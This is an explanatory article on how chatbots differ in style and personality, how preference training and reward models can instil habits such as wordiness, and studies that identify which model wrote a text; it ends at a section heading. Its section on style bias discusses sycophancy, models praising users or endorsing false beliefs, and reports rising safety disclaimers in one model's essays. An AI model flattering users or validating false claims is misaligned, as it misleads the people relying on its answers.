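# Differences in style and personality between chatbots, and style bias in judgements of their answers

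## What style, personality and preference judgements mean for chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, systems that write text piece by piece, and each developer trains its own. The leading models agree about the facts on many everyday questions but differ in style. One writes two lines where another fills a page, one uses many headings and emojis, and another tends to open by praising the question. These habits matter because users and developers often compare answers, either by reading them or with automated graders, and style as well as correctness can affect the result.

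In a small example from *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), several models explained the acronym HTTP (Hypertext Transfer Protocol, the rules by which browsers fetch web pages). All of them got it right, so a test that checks only the meaning of the acronym would give them all full marks, but their styles differed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept its answer very short. The models from Anthropic and Mistral wrote more engaging answers, with more bold type and emojis, and Anthropic's Claude was the wordiest of the group. Style can also vary under a single model name. In an earlier version of *Feedback Forensics*, which put the same question to other models, GPT-4o used more bold type and emojis inside ChatGPT than in the standard version that OpenAI offered to programmers.

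### Style, idiosyncrasy and personality

Style is the way an answer presents its content. In RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, style includes tone, bullet lists, hedging, length and markdown (the typed symbols that a chat window displays as bold text or headings). An idiosyncrasy is any pattern in a model's output that helps distinguish it from other models. It may be a matter of style, or just a word that the model uses more often than other models do.

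"Personality" needs more care, because researchers use it, and its near-synonyms, for different things.

The broadest notion is the "vibe", which *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines as "an axis along which a pair of texts can differ", provided that people can perceive the difference. One such axis runs from formal to friendly, and a judge can place one answer above, below or level with another on it. The definition does not exclude content, and *VibeCheck* even describes correctness as a vibe, the one on which traditional evaluations have focused.

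Lambert defines a model's character more narrowly in *Character training*, an essay published on Interconnects in February 2025, as "the manner of its response, rather than the content". His 2026 book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, broadens this to personality, values and/or manner. In an example from the book that fits the narrower definition, researchers trained one small model into several personalities and asked each version where to buy steroids. Every version refused, each in its own voice. Values fit that definition less easily, since a model with different values might well have answered the question.

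A third tradition borrows from psychology. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) define personality as an entity's "characteristic patterns of thought, feeling, and behavior" and measure it with questionnaires, as psychologists do in people. They gave 18 models, all now old, a 300-item and a 44-item test of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). For each item, such as "I am the life of the party", they recorded the point on the rating scale to which the model gave the highest probability, and they repeated the tests across 1,250 variations of the surrounding instructions. The scores were more consistent for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. They call the resulting personality "synthetic" and recognise that a model can describe itself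 as agreeable on a questionnaire but not behave agreeably elsewhere. The tests are also limited for comparing chatbots because, as Findeis and colleagues point out, tests built for people don't cover wordiness, formatting, follow-up questions or refusals, which are much of what users notice.

Findeis and colleagues therefore define a personality trait as a characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from those of other models and that people do not commonly count as a capability. This includes writing style but excludes skill at coding. From here on, "personality" refers to these observable patterns in text and implies nothing about inner experience.

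Under this definition, a trait exists only relative to other models and to a set of prompts. If every chatbot were equally polite, politeness would not be a trait of any of them. The line between traits and capabilities is also not sharp. The forty characteristics that Findeis and colleagues test include being "more factually correct", which most people would surely call a capability, though they allow for this by referring to personality "and related behavioural traits".

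### How a judge's taste can become a model's habit

Developers make a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it is a poor assistant and may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with examples of prompts and good answers for the model to imitate. Developers then train the model on preferences. The classic form of this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

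Developers use preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. An annotator (a paid worker, a user or another AI system) sees two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The records of these choices are called preference data. The chosen answer only has to be better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. Some collection forms let annotators mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The training signal contains only that result, not the annotator's reason for the choice.

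Next, the developer trains a reward model on this data. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Both approaches push the chatbot towards the kinds of answers that were chosen in the preference data.

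Chatbots can become wordy without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose annotators slightly prefer longer answers. Length then helps to predict which answer won, and a reward model can learn to use it as a cue. The reward model will give longer answers extra credit, including on prompts that no annotator saw. Training the chatbot to raise that score makes its answers longer, even when a question needs only one line. Developers also prefer to collect new comparisons on their current models' output, so the next round of judging can start from text that is already longer.

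Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported early on, in *A Long Way to Go*, that RLHF often leads models to write longer outputs. Lambert suggests that this tendency begins because a longer answer can seem more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to someone judging quickly, and the model learns the average taste of many such judges.

He also prints two answers that show the change. Both explain what RLHF is, and they come from Tülu 3 models with the same pretrained base, one before preference training and one after. The earlier model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The later one wrote two paragraphs, a numbered list of five points with bold labels, and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert judges that the two answers contain similar information. The later model was trained with a version of DPO that includes a control on length, which makes the growth a little more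 striking, though a single pair of answers can only illustrate the effect.

A model's manner can come from character training, in which developers set out to build particular traits, as well as from preference data. Anthropic added character training with Claude 3, aiming at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. According to Amanda Askell of Anthropic, whose account Lambert reproduces, the team writes descriptions of the traits. The model then generates relevant prompts, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the descriptions. This step uses no human preference data. A chatbot's warmth might therefore come from annotators who preferred warm answers or from a trait description its developer wrote.

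### Three questions that run together

If a model uses a lot of bold text and wins many comparisons, that does not show that users like bold or that the developer's training taught the model to use it for that reason. Rival models may use just as much bold, or voters may have chosen the model for its facts. The bold may also come from an instruction that the developer places before every conversation, rather than from rewards in training.

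It helps to keep apart whether models differ, whether judges reward the difference, and whether the reward caused it.

Researchers can test whether models differ without measuring preferences. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to name the model behind each response. With five models, blind guessing succeeds one time in five. A much better score on texts the classifier has not seen before means that the models write differently, but not that users care about the difference. Dunlap and colleagues check whether different judges agree about each vibe, whether one model consistently ranks higher on it than another, and, separately, whether it helps to predict which answer users prefer. They give frequent use of the letter "e" as an example of a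 difference that could identify a model without mattering to users.

The largest source of data on whether judges reward differences between chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from users' votes between two anonymous models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the leaderboard's scores for length and markdown, and the ranking changed, which is evidence that votes and style are correlated. But nobody assigned the styles at random, so Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, describes the analysis as observational. It gives the example of a reasoning question where one answer spells out the steps. The steps make the answer longer and may also make it better, and the votes alone can't be used to tell whether voters rewarded the length or the quality. Arena's *Sentiment Control* (2025) gives the same caution about cheerful answers, which may also be better.

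An experiment gets around this by changing one feature of an answer to make a counterfactual pair, then recording which version judges prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such pairs to isolate length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user, and compares the preferences of models with those of people. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models to see which flaws each kind of judge would tolerate. These experiments are somewhat artificial, since answers that a researcher has altered may not resemble the ones people meet in use.

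The causal question is the hardest. Answering it requires training experiments in which researchers start from one model, change only the preference data or the reward, and see whether the habit appears. Finding that annotators favour a trait and that released models have it is not enough. When Findeis and colleagues write that a dataset "encourages" a trait, they mean that the recorded preferences correlate with it, and they decline to infer cause or intent. Even a clean training experiment shows only that a reward can produce a habit. Whether it did so in a particular commercial chatbot depends on data that outsiders rarely see. According to Lambert, even among open models, none had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it as of 2026. Researchers outside the companies can therefore study the first two questions directly for the best-known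 chatbots, but mostly have to argue about the causal one by analogy.

### When a preference for style is a bias

An ideal judge would still consider style, because the way an answer presents its facts affects how readily a reader takes them in. A numbered list suits someone who is installing software step by step, but it can break an argument into disconnected pieces. A long answer may be long because it contains the derivation. For some requests, there is little to judge besides style. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better, a question with no correct answer to check against.

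Style bias is a preference for a manner of answering that the quality of the content does not explain. A bias towards longer answers is usually called verbosity bias. Someone who picks the longer of two answers because it covers a case that the shorter one left out is not showing style bias. Detecting bias requires holding the content equal, which is difficult because changing an answer's style can also change how useful it is. Adding a hundred words to an answer without adding information tends to make it worse to read, so a test that uses padded answers measures a taste for padding more than a taste for length. Removing the layout from a recipe keeps every fact but makes the recipe harder to cook from.

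The last case also shows that a bias in this technical sense need not be a fault. A cook has good reason to prefer a numbered recipe to the same words in one block. The bias becomes a problem when style outweighs content, so that a well-laid-out wrong answer beats a plain right one, or when training extends a mild and reasonable preference to conversations where it does not suit.

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant. It can be a matter of manner or of content. A compliment at the top of an answer only affects the manner and could be deleted without loss, but a model that endorses a user's false belief has got the content wrong. Lambert thinks that sycophancy is harder to keep out of preference data than wordiness or formatting habits are. Anyone can count words, but people have a weakness for agreement, and the instructions to annotators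 often do not mention it. He passes on a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. A second person would presumably be less swayed by flattery aimed at the first. But a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time from the answer the annotator chose, which hardly works if someone else is the judge.

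## Experiments that identify which model wrote a text

If a program can identify which chatbot wrote a text more often than it would by guessing, the chatbots don't all write the same way. A score near the level of guessing is harder to interpret, because the program may have been too weak to find a difference.

### Five chat models and one classifier

The main experiment in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, from February 2025, used five chat models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All five developers have released newer models since, so the particular habits it found may be out of date.

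Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to all five models, so the topic of a response could not reveal its source. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, using 10,000 to train the classifier and the other 1,000 to test it. To build the classifier, they started with a text-embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. They added a final layer with one output per chatbot and trained the result to identify the source of a response. The classifier used at most the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of each response.

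The classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the held-back responses, compared with 20% for guessing. It was more accurate when choosing between only two models, reaching 97.2% even on the hardest pair, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The task doesn't require a sophisticated classifier, since ELMo, an embedding model from 2018, reached 90.8% with all five models.

Sun and colleagues also ran the test on four smaller open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Accuracy was 96.3% for the "instruct" versions, which have been through post-training, and 87.3% for the base versions, which have only been through pretraining. Guessing would give 25%. So some differences between models exist before any annotator has compared two answers. The base models were continuing passages of web text while the instruct models were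 answering prompts, so the gap between the two accuracies doesn't measure the contribution of post-training.

### What the controls rule out

Length and formatting help the classifier a little, but it is still accurate without either. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to the prompts for the four instruct models. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the instruction asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text without bold, lists or other markup.

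The classifier might also have learned something peculiar to one set of prompts. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained it on the instruct models' responses to one set and tested it on their responses to another. They used four sets, two of which contain real conversations between users and chatbots. Accuracy across sets ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%.

A classifier could also be detecting the settings a model runs under instead of the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one, often partly at random, using a rule the developer chooses. Sun and colleagues had Llama write responses under four common rules and trained classifiers to tell the rules apart in pairs. Accuracy was between 50.0% and 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. When the task was to identify which of five levels of randomness had been used, accuracy was 37.9%,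 where guessing gives 20%. The settings do affect the text detectably, but much too weakly to explain the main result.

Models in the same family share much of their training and, as expected, are harder to tell apart. A classifier distinguished the 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. (Parameters are a model's adjustable internal numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The 14 and 32 billion versions were the hardest pair to tell apart, at 63.1% in a two-way test. A classifier separated the base and instruct versions of the 7 billion model with 96.8% accuracy. Post-training seems to change how a model writes more than a change of size does, at least in this family.

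In one control, the classifier saw only the first token of a response and still identified the model about half the time, for both the chat models and the instruct models. Accuracy rose with the length of the excerpt and levelled off after about 256 tokens. The first token is informative because chatbots have habitual openings. GPT-4o tended to begin with "Certainly", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often referred back to the prompt with a phrase such as "According to the text".

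### Vocabulary, layout and meaning

To find out which features of a response reveal the model that wrote it, Sun and colleagues altered the responses to remove one kind of information and keep another, then trained classifiers on the altered texts. The table gives the percentage of responses that the classifiers attributed to the correct model.

| What the classifier saw | Five chat models | Four instruct models | Four base models |
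|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and markup removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Markup only, with the words blanked out | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
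| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Shuffling a text's words destroys its grammar and argument, leaving only which words occur and how often. That information is nearly enough to identify a chat model. A much simpler program, which weighs single words and two-word phrases by how characteristic they are, reached 85.5% accuracy. The phrases that helped it most often marked transitions or emphasis, such as "overall" and "such as" for GPT-4o and "based on" for Claude. Claude also used the very common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models.

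Shuffling the letters removes most of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Sun and colleagues describe the result as approaching chance, and the five models' letter frequencies are almost identical, but the accuracy of 39.1% is still nearly double the 20% expected from guessing. Response length, which shuffling doesn't change, may account for some of the difference.

Vocabulary is sufficient to identify a model, as the results with shuffled words show, but it is not necessary. When another model, such as the smaller GPT-4o mini, paraphrased the responses, accuracy for the chat models stayed above 91%. It was about the same after translation into Chinese, which leaves hardly any English words. The clues overlap, so the rows of the table are not shares that add up to a whole.

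Sun and colleagues infer that meaning matters more than exact word choice in predicting the source. This may be a little too strong, because a faithful paraphrase or translation also keeps the order of the points, the number of examples and the amount of detail, which lie somewhere between meaning and style. The one-paragraph summaries are better evidence about content, because they discard most of the detail and arrangement. Accuracy on them dropped to 58.1%, which is still almost three times chance. The five models' answers to the same prompt apparently differed somewhat in content.

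Sun and colleagues showed a language model 35 pairs of responses with the names hidden and asked it to list how the two sources differed. It described GPT-4o's responses as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's as concise and plain. Four different models used as judges gave much the same description. But when Findeis and colleagues put the HTTP question to newer models, Claude's answer was the wordiest of the group. Although this is only one question, it suggests that such descriptions apply to a specific version of a model rather than to the whole brand.

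### Habits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, known as synthetic data. Sun and colleagues tested how this affects a classifier's ability to tell models apart. When they trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained one copy of the Qwen2.5 base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

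Only the training text changed in these experiments, so the results are direct evidence about what causes differences in style. A model trained on another model's answers also picks up that model's idiosyncrasies, even unwanted ones. The experiments tested only imitation, so they don't show what effect preference data would have.

Sun and colleagues added a sixth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, whose training included a lot of synthetic text. They trained a classifier on responses from five of the six models, then had it assign responses from the one left out to one of those five. It attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to ChatGPT, and it usually attributed Claude's and Gemini's to ChatGPT too. It attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's responses to Phi-4. These results don't establish a model's ancestry. The classifier had to choose one of five models, so even the nearest may not be very similar, and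 a resemblance doesn't show whether either model was copied from the other.

### Naming the lab without training examples

Sun and colleagues needed thousands of labelled responses from each model. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text* that the strongest chatbots can do a similar task without any. They gave a model a single text and asked it to name the developer, model family and version that produced it. The model could not search the web, and the prompt contained no list of candidates and no examples, although its training data presumably included plenty of chatbot prose.

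The texts came from 34 models made by 11 labs and released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same 25 prompts per genre, which gave 2,542 texts after a few refusals. Five models acted as detectors. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each detector named the right lab.

| Detector | Texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts by the other eight labs | All texts |
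|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |

The best three detectors score about 98% or more on texts from the three largest labs' models, but none scores above 35% on texts from the other labs' models. The lower scores are averages over models with very different results. Fable 5.2 recognised 92% of the texts by Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, but hardly any by some newer models from other labs.

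The 98% is also limited because it counts only texts that came from the three labs. A detector that always answered "Anthropic" would score 100% on Claude's texts and be useless. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash come close to this, answering OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text. Fable 5.2 is far better, but Desai and colleagues found that only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers and 39% of its "OpenAI" answers were right, because it also attributed much of the smaller labs' text to those two labs. This kind of accuracy matters to anyone with an unlabelled text, but the percentages depend on the mix of texts, and 21 of the 34 models here came from the smaller labs.

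Detectors could rarely identify the exact version. Fable 5.2 named the right model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and the best detectors usually named an older model from the same lab. But Opus 5.5 correctly identified the lab behind two models released after it, so some habits must last from one version to the next, even if a full profile does not. Detectors also showed little sign of being better at identifying their own writing. Opus 5.5 traced 83.8% of its own texts to Anthropic, a smaller share than for the other three Claude models in the test.

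### What the detectors report about each lab

Each detector had to list the features it noticed, quote the text and name the deciding factor. Desai and colleagues pooled these explanations into a profile of each lab, keeping only the features that a detector mentioned clearly more often for that lab than for any other. The three best detectors largely agreed.

In their description, OpenAI's models hedge their claims and point out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details. They often use aphorisms and, in stories, one-line paragraphs. They use curly quotation marks and leave out the comma before "and" in a list.

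Anthropic's models treat opposing views charitably and write with a dry wit. Their stories repeat motifs and end quietly, and the quotes in their news articles are suspiciously polished. The models also put spaces around dashes.

Google's models use many adjectives, intensifiers and stock phrases. The news articles they write contain made-up named sources and quotations, and the made-up people tend to have the same common names. Gemini also mixes curly and straight quotation marks in the same text.

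These profiles describe stories, news and opinion pieces, and a chatbot explaining a spreadsheet formula may show few of the same traits. The profiles also consist of reasons that the detectors gave for their verdicts. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by producing likely text, so the stated reasons may not match the computation behind the verdicts.

Desai and colleagues tested whether a detector's stated reasons affected its verdicts in a separate task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. In 9.5% of its explanations of wholly human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. If those verdicts had depended on the date, changing it should have changed them. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, and at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on either the prose or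 the ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The same edit changed 29 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdicts about who had the ideas from human to AI, so the dates did influence that model. A comparable test of the lab profiles would be to straighten the curly quotation marks in OpenAI's texts and see whether the detector still named OpenAI. Without such a test, the profiles are better read as descriptions of the writing that several models agree on than as accounts of how those models identify it.

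### Why Kimi K3 is mistaken for Claude

Some of the errors follow a pattern. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. They also misidentified GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Zhipu, as Claude. They attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.7 and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

One explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sun and colleagues had already shown that such training can pass on idiosyncrasies, and Desai and colleagues recount public claims that it happened. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and others, all of them its competitors, of distilling Claude. A US government advisory says that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5, and Elon Musk testified that his own company, xAI, had "partly" distilled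 OpenAI's models.

A detector may also fall back on a famous name when it meets a model it doesn't know. This looks like the better explanation for most of the open-weight models' texts that the detectors credited to Claude, because the detectors cited few of the traits that set Claude apart. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions, because all three detectors noted Claude's dry wit in these two models' texts and found it much less often in those of earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 credited Moonshot with 93% and 77% of the texts from the two preceding Kimi releases, but with none of K3's. Desai and colleagues found the same shifts using stylometry, the statistical measurement of countable features of style.

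Kimi K3 probably does write more like Claude than its predecessors did, but the cause is less certain. Distillation would produce the resemblance, but similar preference data, similar instructions to annotators, or the growing amount of Claude's writing on the web might also produce it. Desai and colleagues say only that the errors are consistent with the reports of distillation. Determining the cause would require the training records.

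### Fingerprints from token transitions

The detectors in both experiments have trouble with models that were not in their training data. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this problem in book-length texts. Ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet and Kimi K2, wrote 325 books averaging 49,000 words, using the same procedure of outlining a book and then writing it segment by segment. The evaluation then held out one model at a time. Existing attribution methods did much worse on the held-out model, with drops of as much as 70% even when there was plenty of training text.

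Their alternative, TRACE, measures how predictable each token in a book is, regardless of what the words mean. It runs the book through a small language model such as GPT-2, which ranks every token in its vocabulary at each position by how likely it is to come next. TRACE records the rank of the token the author actually used. A rank of 1 means the author chose the most predictable token, and a rank of 500 means the choice was surprising.

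TRACE then records the transitions between the ranks of neighbouring tokens. If four tokens in a row have ranks 1, 1, 40 and 2, the transitions are (1, 1), (1, 40) and (40, 2). Counting these pairs over a whole book, with similar ranks grouped together, gives a square grid that serves as the book's fingerprint. The grid shows, for instance, how often a surprising word follows a predictable one. To identify the source of a new text, TRACE computes its fingerprint and finds the closest one among books of known origin, using a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

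A second version replaces rank with entropy, which measures how uncertain the small model is about the next token. If p is the probability that the small model gives a candidate token, the entropy is the sum of −p log p over all candidates. It is low after "the United States of" and high at the start of a new sentence. Since entropy varies continuously, this version smooths the pairs of neighbouring values into a density map instead of counting them in cells.

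Shetty and colleagues report that TRACE works well on unfamiliar genres and authors, even with only a few training books per model. When they plotted single-genre books by their entropy fingerprints, the books grouped by model, whereas ordinary embeddings, which capture content, grouped them by genre. They had already removed curly quotation marks and similar characters, the typographic clues that Desai and colleagues' detectors often cited. Models therefore seem to differ in the rhythm of predictable and surprising words as well as in vocabulary and layout.

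### A difference that a program finds and a reader may not

A classifier can identify a model from differences that people don't notice. TRACE uses patterns such as how often a token of rank 40 follows a token of rank 1, which no reader perceives. The other methods can also add up hundreds of tiny differences, such as a slightly lower rate of "the", that a person would miss in a single answer. An accuracy of 97% means that the differences are reliable, but they may still be small.

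Accuracy can stay high even as the differences between models shrink. If two models grew more alike but kept one consistent difference, a good classifier would still separate them, so these results are compatible with other studies that find the writing of different models converging. Accuracy also doesn't reflect habits that all chatbots share. If every chatbot padded its answers, the padding would not help tell them apart, even if it annoyed users more than anything else.

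Some identifying habits are easy to notice, such as beginning an answer with "Certainly" or putting every key phrase in bold. Authorship experiments don't collect readers' judgements, so they don't measure whether readers mind these habits.

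## Analyses of what distinguishes one model's writing from another's

To describe differences that a reader could notice, linguists choose particular features, such as sentence length, and count them in each model's texts.

### Feature counts from two generations of models

*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compared two sets of six models on the same prompts. The first set's essays came from an existing 2024 collection and were written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3 models. Rudnicka and Juzek generated the second set's essays in 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 14B and Mistral Nemo. Each model wrote up to 1,000 texts on each of four topics: climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. Most of the models are small or cheap, so the results may not hold for the developers' flagship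 models.

The newer set tended to write longer answers in shorter sentences. Other habits changed in opposite directions depending on the developer. Claude models opened more texts with a safety disclaimer than before, with a high of 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the rate in OpenAI's models dropped sharply, to 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The models differed most strikingly in their use of contractions such as "don't" and "it's". Rudnicka and Juzek counted these only in the essays on health misinformation. The table gives some of their counts per million words.

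| Model | Set | All contractions | With "not" (don't, isn't) | With "is" or "has" (it's, that's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 30,612 | 14,549 | 9,225 |
| Mistral Nemo | 2026 | 7,505 | 932 | 5,251 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2026 | 4,908 | 1,048 | 3,409 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2026 | 2,260 | 226 | 1,961 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 1,564 | 1,358 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 1,236 | 723 | 351 |
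| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 5,502 | 80 | 4,876 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 2,550 | 29 | 2,041 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 120 | 13 | 104 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 used a contraction about every 33 words, and GPT-5.4 Mini about every 800. The earlier Claude Haiku used a twelfth as many as Haiku 4.5, so frequent contractions are a trait of that version rather than of Claude models in general. Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Flash had fairly similar totals, but Qwen3 mostly shortened "is" and "has", while Gemini mostly shortened "not".

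Contractions with "not" rose from an average of 97 per million words in the 2024 set to 857 in the 2026 set, even without Claude Haiku 4.5. The change in contractions overall was less clear, since the older Llama 3.1 70B used more than four of the six models in the 2026 set.

Contractions are easy to miscount. The models used eight different characters as apostrophes, and Rudnicka and Juzek's searches missed some contractions until they allowed for all eight.

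### A map drawn from common words

To compare more than contractions, Rudnicka and Juzek cut the essays on health misinformation into samples of 10,000 words and counted how often each of 150 common words appeared in each sample. They then used principal component analysis, which reduces these measurements to a few that can be plotted on a simple map.

Principal component analysis finds the lines along which writing samples vary most. With only two words, such as "because" and "individuals", each sample would be a dot on an ordinary graph, positioned by how often it uses each word. If samples that often use "because" rarely use "individuals", the dots form a slanted band. The first line runs along this band, and a sample's position on it summarises most of what sets the sample apart. The method works the same way with 150 words, which require a graph with 150 dimensions. It then finds a second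 line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Here the first line captured 37.6% of the variation between samples and the second 11.6%. The analysis did not use release dates, but the first line nearly separated the older models from the newer ones. The six older models averaged between 5.3 and 10.8 on it, and five of the six newer ones averaged between −11.3 and −2.1. The sixth, Mistral Nemo, averaged 4.6. It came out in mid-2024, so its position near the older models fits the pattern.

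Words typical of the older end include "individuals", "information", "professionals" and "promote", while those typical of the newer end include "because", "truth", "real", "not" and "but". Rudnicka and Juzek describe this as a shift from formal prose full of nouns to a more direct and argumentative style.

They also ran Mistral 7B twice more in 2026, and the new texts were close to the model's 2024 texts on the first line, so the shift doesn't seem to come from generating the texts later. But the map covers a single topic, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have models in both sets, so the choice of models may explain part of the shift.

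Rudnicka and Juzek compare each model's profile to an idiolect, linguists' term for one person's habits of expression, though they acknowledge that the comparison could make models sound like people. In an earlier study of texts about diabetes, Rudnicka found that ChatGPT tended to write "glucose" and Gemini tended to write "sugar".

### From marker words to verbal tics

Early work on these habits focused on marker words such as "delve" and "intricate", which became more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review this history in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*. Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 such words by tracking trends in scientific abstracts and comparing human abstracts with ones by GPT-3.5. They thought preference training was a plausible cause but could not confirm it. Kobak and colleagues (2025) tracked the vocabulary of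 more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

These estimates apply to large collections and can't show who wrote a particular abstract. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026), "notably" was roughly 60 times more likely to appear in abstracts that an AI had rephrased than in the human originals. However, the use of such words already varied between fields before language models existed, and varied even more between countries within a field, so a scientist may write "notably" because it was already common among their colleagues.

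A word can also be frequent because it suits the context. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation calls for. They sort tics into seven categories and give a question for judging each one in context.

| Category | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | Frequent use of "delve" | Is the word more common than in similar human writing, and does it add a needed distinction? |
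| Stock framing | The same opening, or an offer to continue | Does it help the reader, or appear whatever the task? |
| Rhetorical template | Formulaic contrasts, inflated significance | Does it advance the argument? |
| Praise and validation | Routine approval of a question or plan | Is the praise proportionate, and does the model assess the claim itself? |
| Canned empathy | The same reassurance for different troubles | Does it address the particular case? |
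| Local repetition | Repeated clauses or explanations | Does the repetition teach or summarise something? |
| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, headings, caveats | How much useful information does the reader get for the effort? |

Wu and colleagues propose two measures to separate frequent phrases from unneeded ones: the share of a model's answers that contain the phrase, and the share that contain at least one use of it that a reader judges unnecessary or inappropriate. If, for example, 60 of 100 answers end with an offer of more help, and the offer is pointless in 45 of them, the measures are 0.60 and 0.45. If "however" appears in 70 of the same answers but is used needlessly in only 5, its measures are 0.70 and 0.05. The offer of help is therefore much more of a tic, even though "however" is more frequent.

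A computer can find the phrases for the first measure, but the second requires someone to read them in context. A contrast such as "this is a delay, not a cancellation" may correct a real misunderstanding or just add emphasis, and the grammar is the same either way. Longer answers also give any phrase more chances to appear, so a fair comparison has to allow for length.

Nobody seems to have made such comparisons for the newest models. Wu and colleagues checked the models that eight developers offered on 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of their verbal habits. The stronger studies cover older models, while much of the evidence on current ones comes from users' posts, often without the full prompts and answers. Users also disagree. One found the prose of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dense and tiring to read, while another praised its precise wording in fiction. Xiaomi also kept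 the name MiMo-V2.6-Pro when it replaced that model with a modified version three days after launch, so tests a few days apart could measure different models.

### Having a language model find the differences

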